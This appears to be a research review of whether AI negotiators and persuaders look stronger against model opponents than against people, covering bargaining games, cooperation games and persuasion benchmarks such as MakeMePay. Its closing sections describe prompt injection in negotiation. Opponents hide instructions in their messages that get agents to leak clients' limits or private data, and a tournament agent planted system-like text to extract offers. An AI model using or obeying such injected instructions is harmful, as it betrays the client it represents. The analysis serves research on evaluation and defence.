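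Some of the gap may come from differences in the set-up. The students had just been coached on this kind of negotiation, and they did the exercise at home as a final assignment. The model opponents had the private planning prompts but no coaching. On the other hand, every student who completed a deal entered a $200 lottery, which gave them a reason to settle. GPT-5 might also have taken more from an ordinary job candidate, since most people have less training than these students.

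The inflation also depends heavily on the opponent. Against Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 would do only about 5 points better than it did against the students, a difference that could easily be chance. This fits the catch-up view, but the rest of the table doesn't. ERNIE 4.5, which ranked last or nearly last overall, was almost as hard to beat as Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5 would take 70% of the surplus from the newer GPT-5.2.

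### People may bargain differently with an AI

The students presumably knew they were negotiating with an AI, which may have made them tougher. The Osaka experiment by Fu and colleagues gives an idea of how large this effect could be. Its 78 participants divided 100 points with either another person or GPT-5.4 and knew which model they were facing.

People's opening offers averaged 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 points to GPT-5.4. They offered an even split to a person 27 times out of 130, and to the model 9 times out of 130. If people are equally harsh in a job negotiation, this 3.5-point difference would explain about a fifth of the gap in Hire Talent.

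People accepted unfair opening offers (those below 50 points) about as often from GPT-5.4 (86.0%) as from other people (85.3%). In a third condition, where an AI agent's earnings could go to another participant, they accepted 97.6% of such offers. Participants had to infer from the payment rules that someone else could receive the earnings. A company's AI purchasing agent also earns money for someone, so people may be easier on it than on an AI that plays for points nobody receives.

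In the experiment, GPT-5.4 accepted 82.9% of people's unfair opening offers, about as often as people did. The model's acceptance rate therefore doesn't seem to explain why people got away with lower offers.

The difference came after a refusal. When two people played, 15 opening offers failed, and 11 of those negotiations ended with both players getting nothing. When a person played GPT-5.4, 38 opening offers failed but only 5 negotiations ended that way. The likely reason is that GPT-5.4's counteroffers were much more generous. They gave the other player 58 points on average, while people's counteroffers gave 27 points to a person and 19 to the model. (These averages come from only 15 to 20 counteroffers each.)

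A counteroffer of 58 looks soft, but it is close to the textbook solution:

1. If the talks reach the third and last stage, the first player makes the final offer and can claim all 100 points. By then, that player's points are worth only 36% of their original value, so the claim is worth 36.
2. In the second stage, the first player's points are worth 60% of their original value, so 60 points are also worth 36.
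3. The second player should therefore offer 60 points and keep 40. The second player's points have fallen to 40% of their value, so those 40 points are worth 16.

By the same logic, the second player should accept any opening offer above 16, but GPT-5.4 didn't. In all 20 of its refusals in the main AI condition, it turned down more than its own counteroffer would have earned it. People did the same in 11 of 15 refusals when playing another person and in all 18 when playing GPT-5.4. So the model was as willing as people to give up earnings to refuse an unfair offer, but it then settled on terms that people would rarely have proposed.

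### Better arithmetic doesn't make a tougher negotiator

The catch-up view assumes that models concede less as they get better at working out what a deal is worth. Zhu and colleagues checked whether each model correctly calculated its own payoff at the end of a negotiation. This table compares those results with the models' average shares in Hire Talent and the licensing negotiation, without the planning prompts:

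| Model | Calculated its payoff correctly | Share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 55.7% |
| o4-mini (high reasoning effort) | 95.8% | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.0% | 58.9% |
| Grok 3 | 15.3% | 50.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 46.2% |

The reasoning-trained o4-mini nearly always calculated its payoff correctly but took the smallest share of any of the 13 models, while Grok 3 usually got its payoff wrong and took half. Across 3,270 deals that benefited both sides, Zhu and colleagues found that calculating more accurately than the opponent had no detectable effect on a model's share once they controlled for which models were playing. A model may not need an exact total to tell which of two offers is better.

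The models that sometimes accepted less than their walk-away value were mostly poor calculators, so arithmetic still seems to matter for avoiding losses.

Toughness also varied between tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 took the largest share when there were several issues to trade, but only 44.7% when it haggled over the contractor's price. On that task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 41.7% and GPT-5.2 took 51.0%, well below the older GPT-5's 63.1%. These results fit the mismatch view better than the idea of steady improvement.

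The best models are good at finding deals that help both sides. In another job negotiation, 23 pairs of students averaged 87.4% of the largest possible total surplus. Pairs of GPT-5 averaged 96.0% and pairs of Gemini 3 Pro 95.3%, both significantly better than the students. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 80.0%, significantly worse. With the planning prompts, no model did significantly worse than the students.

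These totals come from mirror-play, where each model negotiates with a copy of itself, so they can't show which models give way. When different models faced each other in the multi-issue negotiations, Opus 4.5 took the most from its opponents, despite its poor total against its own copy.

### Stronger agents in a market for real goods

Stronger models get better prices from weaker ones. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Each person told Claude what they wanted to trade and on what terms, and the agents then haggled without further human input. In the real run, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

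Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two of them, each person's agent had an even chance of being Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, or Opus 4.5, its strongest at the time. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, which are substantial differences given a median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

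The two effects nearly cancel, so switching every buyer and seller from Haiku to Opus would raise the average price by only 23 cents. Opus is clearly tougher than Haiku, but both could still be softer than people, and nobody in this market haggled in person to provide a comparison. Anthropic also notes that Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities, which would exaggerate their advantage in bargaining.

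Telling an agent to be aggressive had no significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they set higher asking prices. The employees chose their own instructions, and Claude judged which ones were aggressive, so this is a weaker test than assigning instructions at random.

The more controlled follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), points to the same conclusion. Agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices, and the researchers re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This suggests that a tester can't always make a soft opponent firmer by adding an instruction to its prompt, although Han and colleagues' disagreeable buyers conceded far less than their agreeable ones.

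Opus's $2.45 saving as a buyer in Project Deal was about 12% of the average price. The loss from using a weaker agent can be smaller. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more in retail negotiations. It also describes an agent that bought an iPhone for $900 when its user wanted to spend $500, a mistake that would raise any seller's score.

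Evidence from simulated negotiations also favours some stronger models. In a study by Bergemann and colleagues, the reasoning-trained o3 was the most successful buyer. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) announces a comparison of five leading models without giving results. It probably refers to the same study, since the numbers match and Dirk Bergemann is a Yale economist.

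### Reasoning makes models less generous, not always harder to exploit

Reasoning training could make a model less willing to give things away. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared four models with reasoning versions from the same developers. In the dictator game, the model gives any part of a sum to a player who has no say. The other two games in the table are the prisoner's dilemma and the shared-pool game, and each figure comes from 100 trials:

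| Model | Share given away | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to shared pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 | 42.0% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 29.7% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0% | 100% | 99% |
| The same, with extended thinking | 32.1% | 96% | 93% |

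The reasoning version gave less in every game. When o1 and GPT-4o played the shared-pool game in mixed groups, o1 earned more by keeping its own money while GPT-4o contributed. An agent like o1 would therefore score higher in a test against GPT-4o than in one against copies of itself.

Although reasoning made o1 stingier with its own money, it did not make o1 any harder to exploit in the ultimatum game. The lowest offer o1 would accept averaged 6.8% of the money, compared with 10.0% for GPT-4o, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1's minimum was 21.9%, compared with 10.0% for DeepSeek-V3. Many people refuse a 10% offer, so a greedy proposer would probably do better against o1 than against people.

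It is also unclear how much of the change comes from reasoning itself. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o work through 15 steps before deciding, its contribution rate in the shared-pool game fell from 96% to 33%. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in the example they describe, the last one was to "ensure self-interest", which points towards keeping the money.

Reasoning reduces cooperation much less when the same model is compared with and without extended thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated almost as much with extended thinking as without it, although it gave away less in the dictator game. In Affonso's cross-provider study, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it, while the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by only half a percentage point. The largest drops in Li and Shirado's table come from comparing separately released models, which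 may differ in much more than reasoning.

Newer models seem harder to exploit when they can respond to an opponent over time. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against two kinds of scripted opponent. The generous opponent always rewarded cooperation and often forgave betrayal. The extortionate one cooperated just enough to keep the other player cooperating, while making sure it came out ahead.

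Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous opponents and 17.7% with extortionate ones. The older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) also cooperated less with extortionate opponents, but the size of the drop is uncertain. The paper reports a rate of 33.4%, which is identical to its figure for opponents with a bad reputation and may be an error.

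The older models also responded to a picture of the opponent's face shown after each round. They cooperated 54.6% of the time when the face signalled cooperation and 43.6% when it signalled competition. The expressions had no overall effect on the newer models. If models gave way mainly to please the other side, the expressions should have influenced the newer ones too.

This is some of the best evidence for the catch-up view, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. De Melo and colleagues point out that the newer models also differ in size, training data and preference tuning. The older models also sometimes misunderstood the task. In a simpler game where cooperating always earned more, they cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer models always did.

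### Newer models have moved in opposite directions

Affonso's April 2026 study shows why "stronger" can mean different things for different developers. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The human rate of about 37% is only a rough comparison because it comes from one-shot games, while most of the models' games lasted ten rounds.

Cooperation rates moved sharply in opposite directions at OpenAI and Google. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. Size also matters, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. A tester who replaces an old opponent with a new one could therefore get one that cooperates either more or less.

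Anthropic's larger models also cooperated about 30 points more than its small Haiku models, but they faced different opponents. The larger models played only scripted strategies, with one trial per combination of game and strategy, while the Haiku models also played other models. The larger models may have cooperated more partly because their opponents did.

A model can cooperate often and still retaliate when betrayed. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after a betrayal. It was easier to exploit in the last round, where it still cooperated 56.9% of the time even though its opponent could no longer retaliate. People in similar games cooperated 10% to 20% of the time in the last round, and Gemini 3 Pro never did. De Melo and colleagues found a similar split with generous opponents, where Claude always cooperated in the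 last round and GPT-5.2 always defected.

The Nash demand game is the part of Affonso's study closest to haggling. Two players simultaneously name the share they want. If the demands total no more than the whole, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Anthropic's models asked for only 32% to 41%. An opponent who expected a demand of 41% could safely ask for 59%.

Modest demands aren't necessarily a mistake, because a player who asks for slightly too much gets nothing. Affonso also gives no human figure for this game, so the results show that demands from Anthropic's models are below half, but not that people would ask for more.

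## Are model persuadees easier to move than people?

A model persuadee often loses nothing by giving way, unlike a negotiator, which gives up something its prompt told it to value. The persuadee's opinion came from the prompt a moment earlier and the money it hands over isn't real, so it would not be surprising if it were very pliable. The evidence shows that plain models often change position for bad reasons, and that changing the prompt can make them credulous or stubborn. There is much weaker evidence on whether they move further than people on average, because few studies have tested the same persuader on both.

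### What counts as success

OpenAI's MakeMePay and MakeMeSay are games between two models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted both games and seven tests from other researchers, and ran all nine on the same models.

In Dementaviciute and colleagues' version of MakeMePay, the persuader plays a con artist and the target has $100. They exchange messages for up to ten turns, and the target pays by writing a tag with an amount in it. The game ends when the target first pays, when the target withdraws, or when the turns run out. The score is the average number of dollars paid, while OpenAI's best-known result is the share of games that ended in a payment. A con artist who got $5 from every target would score 5 out of 100 on the first measure and 100% on the second.

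In MakeMeSay, the persuader has a secret codeword and up to 15 rounds to get the other model to say it. The persuader wins if the other model says the word first and then fails to guess that it was the codeword. The other model can lose without changing its position or conceding anything, so the game tests how well it detects manipulation more than how pliable it is.

One of the nine tests measures belief change on a five-point scale and divides it by the largest change possible in that direction. A persuadee who moves from 2 to 3 has taken one of three available steps and scores 0.33, while one who moves from 4 to 5 has taken the only available step and scores 1. In another test, which uses no ratings, the persuadee reads a misleading paragraph and answers a factual question. The persuader succeeds if the answer contains the paragraph's false claim.

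How easily a model persuadee gives in depends heavily on its instructions. In a test with everyday requests, the persuadee "accepted almost every request" unless its prompt told it to resist. Three of the nine tests originally had each model persuade a copy of itself, so a model that was hard to persuade would have looked like a poor persuader. Dementaviciute and colleagues gave every persuader the same opponent instead.

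### The same con on people and on models

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) ran MakeMePay with people as the targets. Participants chatted with a GPT-4o con artist for six to ten turns and then decided whether to pay. In the control group, 32.4% paid. OpenAI had reported success rates of up to 57% with a model as the target, so Fan and colleagues suggest that tests between models may overestimate how easily AI can persuade people.

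But the two figures come from different models playing the con artist. *GPT-4.5*, a blog post about OpenAI's results, attributes the 57% to GPT-4.5 and gives GPT-4o's success rate as only 1%. GPT-4o therefore got a smaller share of model targets to pay (1%) than of people (32.4%).

These results don't show that people are easier to persuade than models. Fan and colleagues told participants to treat the task as real, but also that they wouldn't lose any money. The people in the control group who paid gave $61 on average, a lot for someone earning $12 an hour from the study, so they would probably have been more careful with their own money. The control group had 133 people across three scenarios, which leaves only a few dozen in this one. In OpenAI's version, GPT-4o may also have been unwilling to act as a con artist, or bad at it.

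People's resistance can also change. Other participants first spent about 15 minutes on a tutorial in which they played the part of a language model in training. Across all three scenarios, which also included a charity appeal and a hotel booking, the tutorial lowered the odds of persuasion by 42%. A human baseline therefore depends on whom the researchers recruit and what those people already know about AI.

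OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) rates the model's persuasion risk as medium and describes this group of safety tests as a lower bound on what the model could do, because better prompting or further training might bring out more ability. That reasoning is fair for the persuader, but a pliable target could still raise the score above what the same persuader would achieve with people.

### A persuadee whose beliefs depend on each other

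Moore and colleagues tried to build a model persuadee that changes its mind as people do. They first had GPT-5 argue with people, who rated their belief after every message. In a sample of 84, about half moved by only 4 points out of 100 on average. The others moved mostly early in the conversation, then drifted part of the way back, ending an average of 44 points from where they started.

The simulated persuadee stores its beliefs in a *Bayesian network*, a set of probabilities that depend on each other. Each network contains the claim under debate and, on average, three or four supporting beliefs. For example, the claim that social media are making people stupid might depend on whether short videos reduce attention spans. Suppose the persuadee would give the claim a 70% chance if they do and a 20% chance if they don't, and is 40% sure that they do. (These numbers are invented.) Its belief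 in the claim is then

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

If the persuader raises the belief about attention spans from 40% to 60%, belief in the claim rises by only 10 points, to 50%.

The simulator goes through three steps after each message:

1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments. It scores each one for direction, for relevance to particular beliefs, and for its use of logic, emotion and authority.
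2. A formula adjusts the probabilities. Relevant arguments count for more, and so does the type of appeal to which this particular persuadee is susceptible.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

Moore and colleagues compared this persuadee with a plain language model and with a language model whose prompt described the network but which had no formula for updating it:

| Measure | People | Bayesian network | Plain model | Model with network in prompt |
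|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, as rated by GPT-5.4 (0 to 100) | 80.0 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| Error in predicting a particular person's beliefs | 0.151 | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| Gap between arguing for a claim and against it | not tested | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 |
| Extra movement with a naive persuader | not tested | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 |

The impressive result in the first row is one language model's opinion of what seems human. The second row uses real people's beliefs, and there the three persuadees are almost tied. (The figure for people is the error from using one person to predict another who started with similar beliefs.) That check covered only one claim and 76 people. The evidence that the Bayesian network updates its beliefs as people do is therefore still weak.

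The third row measures whether the persuader's side matters. On the claim that felons should regain the right to vote, the model with the network in its prompt moved 92 points towards the claim when the persuader argued for it, and did not move when the persuader argued against it.

The last row is the most useful for judging pliability. The naive persuader offers no arguments and repeats one sentence each turn, saying either that the claim is true or that it is false. The extra movement is how much further beliefs move with this persuader than with GPT-5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The plain model moved 7.6 points further (out of 100) for the repeated sentence than for GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, its belief started at 2.7% and rose to 3.0% with GPT-5 but to 92% with the naive persuader.

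These figures compare each persuadee with itself. No people faced the naive persuader, so +0.076 doesn't mean the model moved 7.6 points further than a person would have. Still, GPT-5's arguments did move people, and a repeated sentence is unlikely to have moved them more. The plain model probably gives far too much weight to bare assertions.

This flaw also affected the ranking of persuaders. Moore and colleagues tested the naive persuader alongside five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The naive persuader came second of six against the plain model, first against the model with the network in its prompt, and last against the Bayesian network. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did much worse against the Bayesian network than against the other two persuadees. A persuader trained against the plain model might simply learn to repeat itself.

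### Which arguments change minds

Chen and colleagues tested models on arguments that had already succeeded or failed with real people. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a symbol called a delta to replies that change their view. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. The replies in each pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models then played the original poster and decided, one reply at a time, whether it had changed their view.

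Half of the replies had succeeded, so random guessing would be right half the time. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and with an even split like this it equals

2 × accuracy − 1

The models matched the posters' decisions only 54% to 59% of the time (kappas of 0.079 to 0.178), with GPT-5.5 doing best.

Four of the eight models accepted more replies than the posters had, three accepted fewer, and one accepted about the same number. The published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33%, compared with 50% for the posters. These results seem to favour the mismatch view.

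However, the posters' rate is 50% only because the researchers chose one success and one failure from each discussion. Most replies on the forum probably fail, in which case the models' treatment of failed replies matters more. Gemini accepted about 75% of them, and even GLM-4.7, the most resistant model, accepted about 27%. In an ordinary discussion, a "resistant" model might therefore still change its mind more often than a person would. (Some posters may have changed their minds without awarding a delta, which would make the models look more gullible than they are.)

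Long replies and links to outside sources worked on both people and models. Other features worked differently:

- Replies that brought in material from outside the original post did better with people and worse with models.
- Confident wording helped with people but had no detectable effect on models.
- Words such as "we" and "our" made models less likely to accept a reply and had no clear effect on people.
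- Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 42% of the people who received them and 24% of the models, though there were only about 60 such replies.

The models also agreed with each other considerably more than they agreed with people, so repeating a test with a second model persuadee is a poor substitute for checking it with people.

Chen and colleagues then asked the same models to predict, as outside observers, whether each reply would change the poster's view. All eight accepted fewer replies and now rejected too many of the successful ones. Gemini's acceptance rate fell from about 80% to about 20%. The researchers suspect sycophancy explains the difference, because a model playing the poster has to answer the challenger directly. People tend to make the opposite mistake of thinking others are easier to persuade than themselves. A tester can make the same model look gullible or stubborn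 by changing its role.

Model and human persuadees can also produce similar average scores. In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) had five people debate a persuader model, then had the model debate simulations of those people based on profiles they had written. The persuader averaged 4.94 out of 9 with the people and 4.77 with the simulations. But the study had only 50 conversations, and the scores came from a judge model that read the transcripts, not from the participants' own ratings. The two sets of scores correlated at about 0.45, so the simulations only roughly predicted how well the persuader would do in a particular conversation.

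### Refusals can make scores too low

A persuader can also score badly because it won't do the task. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran their nine tests on fifteen models, with GPT-4.1 mini as the persuadee whenever a test needed one. Seven different models came first on at least one test. Eight of the nine tests gave reliable rankings, but the average correlation between two of those rankings was only 0.25, and among the five strongest models it was zero.

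Dementaviciute and colleagues count a refusal as zero persuasion. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every game of MakeMePay. It ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion, which persuaders can pass with honest arguments, and in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. Leaving out refusals raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34.

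Some models decline without openly refusing. In the test with false facts, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the falsehood instead of defending it. When it did defend the falsehood, the persuadee gave the false answer 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. If the paragraphs with corrections never misled the persuadee, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score would be

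0.36 × 0.91 ≈ 0.33

The 33% success rate describes what the model does when asked. It could understate a dangerous ability, because someone who got around the model's safety training might see a rate closer to 91%. But the 91% was measured against GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that may be easier to mislead than a person, so it could overstate how well the model would mislead people.

General ability explains part of the disagreement between tests. Scores on the five-point opinion test correlated at 0.90 with a combined measure of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. The correlation was about zero for MakeMePay and −0.57 for the test with false facts, because more capable models declined the false-facts task more often. A high score on the opinion test may therefore reflect little more than general ability.

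The choice of persuadee seemed to make less difference here than in Moore and colleagues' study. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini with Claude Haiku 4.5 in two of the tests, the new persuader rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. But both persuadees were ordinary chat-tuned models, so if the same bad arguments swayed both, the swap wouldn't reveal it. The persuadee's character did matter in a test about eating less meat, which used one simulated person who was easy to persuade and another who was hard to persuade. The persuader rankings from the two had a correlation of −0.30.

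### What trials with people show

Large trials leave little doubt that AI can persuade people. *How do AI models persuade?* describes three experiments by the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, covering over 76,000 participants, 19 models and more than 700 political issues.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Their four experiments had 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions compared with the control group,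 and how much further AI moved them:

| Human persuaders | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, and they could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. No human persuader in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

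AI also persuaded people to donate more real money. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it could provide. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

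Model persuadees may respond to some of the same things as people. In Chen and colleagues' study, longer replies persuaded both models and people more, so a test with a model persuadee could detect part of AI's real advantage. The same test could also give high scores to empty repetition, as Moore and colleagues found.

But Hackenburg and colleagues had no model persuadees, so their results can't validate scores from tests that use model persuadees. AI could outperform champion debaters at persuading people whether model persuadees moved twice as far as people do or half as far. To measure the difference, a researcher could run the same AI persuaders on model persuadees, with the same ten policies and rating questions, and compare the size of the effects and the ranking of the persuaders.

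Even a close match there wouldn't validate MakeMePay or MakeMeSay, because both games require deception, while the AI in the human trials used facts to argue for ordinary policies and a real charity. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that rankings on tests of rational persuasion were almost unrelated to rankings on tests of manipulation. Fan and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing deception on people, but its participants had no money at stake.

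The human trials also measured how long the effect lasts, which model persuadees can't show. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A model persuadee normally retains nothing after the conversation ends, so its score can only correspond to the much larger initial effect.

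## Which tactics work on model opponents but not on people?

In Moore and colleagues' study, a persuader that only repeated one sentence moved the plain model persuadee further than GPT-5's arguments did. The same tactic would probably do badly with people. Similar tricks may work on model opponents in negotiation, and an agent that relied on them would do well in a test but worse than expected once a company deployed it to negotiate with people.

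To show that a tactic is specific to models, a researcher needs a two-sided test: the tactic has to pay against models and fail against people in the same task. Suppose an agent takes 50% of the surplus from both. With a new tactic, it takes 65% from models and 40% from people. The tactic passes the test, and it raises the agent's inflation from 0 to 25 percentage points. In general,

change in inflation = gain against models − gain against people

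A tactic that works on people but works better on models also inflates the score. Even an unpleasant tactic doesn't inflate it if it works equally well on both.

Almost no studies have tested the same tactics on both model opponents and people. Some research only compares which tactics models and people use. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) had models write messages for 1,000 situations from human games of Diplomacy, a board game about alliances. The models' tactics differed substantially from people's. But each test covered a single conversation, so the results don't show whether the models' tactics would have won more games or fewer.

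### Greedy offers in the ultimatum game

A very greedy demand in the one-shot ultimatum game comes closest to working on models but not on people, though the evidence comes from separate experiments. Bianchi and colleagues offered GPT-4 every amount from 0 to 10 units out of 10, with 20 trials of each. It accepted practically every offer above zero, so a proposer who demanded 90% would nearly always get it. In CORE Econ's figures, the same demand does far worse than an even split against the Kenyan farmers but slightly better against the US students, so only the farmers' results contrast with GPT-4's.

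The greedy offer also stopped working on GPT-4 after a small change to the rules. Bianchi and colleagues added a turn in which the player who started with the money had to accept or refuse a final proposal from the other player. Refusing still left both with nothing, but GPT-4 became less likely to accept as the offer got smaller. In the original game, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game by name, and the researchers suspect that it had memorised the textbook answer. If so, the greedy proposer was exploiting that memorised answer rather than the model's agreeableness.

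### Lowering an offer after a refusal

In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, a GPT-4o-mini buyer lowered its offer after a refusal and still got a deal. The seller, Gemini 1.5 Pro, first priced a bicycle at $450. The buyer offered $350, the seller countered with $375, and the buyer then went down to $340.

The paper's prediction that such moves would stall with a person is untested, but it makes sense. By offering $350, the buyer had shown it was willing to pay that much, so a human seller would have good reason to refuse less and might be annoyed enough to walk away.

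The move was probably an accident rather than a strategy. In its private reasoning, the buyer described $375 as above its maximum budget, but the benchmark's budget for this bicycle was $400. Such a mistake can still help the buyer if the seller doesn't challenge it.

The example provides very little evidence that the tactic works on models but not on people. The published dialogue ends after the $340 offer and doesn't show the final price. The paper describes such moves as frequent among small models but doesn't count how often they succeed.

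GPT-4o-mini's style may have suited this particular seller, but the evidence is slight. When five models each bought from Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o-mini scored 1.60 and the larger GPT-4o scored 1.08, on a scale up to 3 that combines price with getting the right product. Against a mixture of opponents, the two almost tied, at 1.24 and 1.25. However, GPT-4o closed only 76% of its deals with the Gemini seller, compared with GPT-4o-mini's 98%, so the score gap may have little to do with reversed offers.

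### Hidden instructions

The strongest candidate is *prompt injection*, an attack in which one side's message contains text that the other side's model mistakes for an instruction it should obey.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) compared this attack with more ordinary forms of pressure. In its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a model negotiates for a simulated client over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. The client sets a limit, lists facts to keep private, and requires the model to ask before taking certain steps. A script plays the other side and concedes by fixed rules, so every model faces the same opponent.

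Liu tested 17 models, whose developers had all released them for anyone to run, in 205 situations. Each situation came in seven versions, one with a cooperative opponent and six with different tactics. A breach means that the model agreed to terms below the client's limit, acted without permission, or revealed something private. A correct outcome requires the right decision about whether to make a deal, with no breach. The table shows how each tactic changed the results, in percentage points, compared with the cooperative opponent:

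| What the opponent does | Breaches | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Hides an instruction in its message | +16 | −12 |
| Fishes for private information | +4 | −3 |
| Sets a false deadline | +1 | 0 |
| Cites a made-up law or policy | 0 | +1 |
| Opens low and concedes slowly | +6 | −7 |
| Stonewalls | +3 | −9 |

The first four tactics changed only the opponent's words, not how it conceded. False deadlines and made-up rules had no statistically significant effect.

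These models weren't more likely to give in when the other side cited the law or insisted that time was running out, although they often obeyed text that looked like a command. This is some evidence against the idea that models simply defer to whoever puts pressure on them, because a deferential model should give in more often to legal and time pressure too.

Following a hidden instruction seems to be a different fault from sycophancy. A sycophantic model tries to please the person it is talking to, while a model that follows a hidden instruction fails to distinguish whose instructions it should follow. Developers train models to follow instructions, so this fault could exist even if raters had never rewarded agreement. Reducing sycophancy wouldn't necessarily fix it.

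Using a better model may not stop the opponent from following hidden instructions. Among Google's Gemma 4 models, the small E2B followed them 5% of the time and the larger 12B 44%, perhaps because E2B was worse at following instructions in general. The two largest Gemma models complied less often than the 12B, at 25% and 31%, and Liu found no significant trend with size. For 9 of the 17 models, some other tactic did more damage than hidden instructions.

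The study doesn't rule out ordinary pliability. A made-up policy could lead a model to accept a poor offer that was still above the client's limit, which wouldn't count as a breach. The models also did badly without any special pressure. On a scale where 0 is the client's limit and 1 is the best deal available, the best model averaged 0.32. A simple rule-based program averaged 0.70, although its rules used some knowledge of how the benchmark works.

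An opponent may not need a trick to learn the client's limit. Depending on the model, the agents told the other side this limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, and none of the tactics changed the rate by more than 3 percentage points. When Liu edited the first message from two of the models to include a sentence revealing the limit, their deals became worse by about 0.3 on the same scale. That is close to a worst case, because the script always exploits a revealed limit and current models often don't.

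Liu had no human negotiators, so the tactics were tested only on models. Some of them might also work on people. In one example, a fake compliance notice got a model to hand over its client's passport number and home address, and fraudsters use fake official letters to get the same information from people. False deadlines and invented authority are also common in fraud against people. If they work better on people than on these models, an agent that uses them would score too low in a test with model opponents.

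### Hidden instructions in a tournament

A tournament at MIT shows how such an attack can affect an agent's score. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026) describes the tournament, in which 278 people from over 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents held 180,098 negotiations over the price of furniture, a rental contract and a job offer.

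Inject+Voss, one of the best agents at claiming value, sent its opponents text that resembled a system instruction and led them to reveal the offers they were prepared to make. If an opponent later proposed something worse, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept that, a question the negotiation author Chris Voss recommends.

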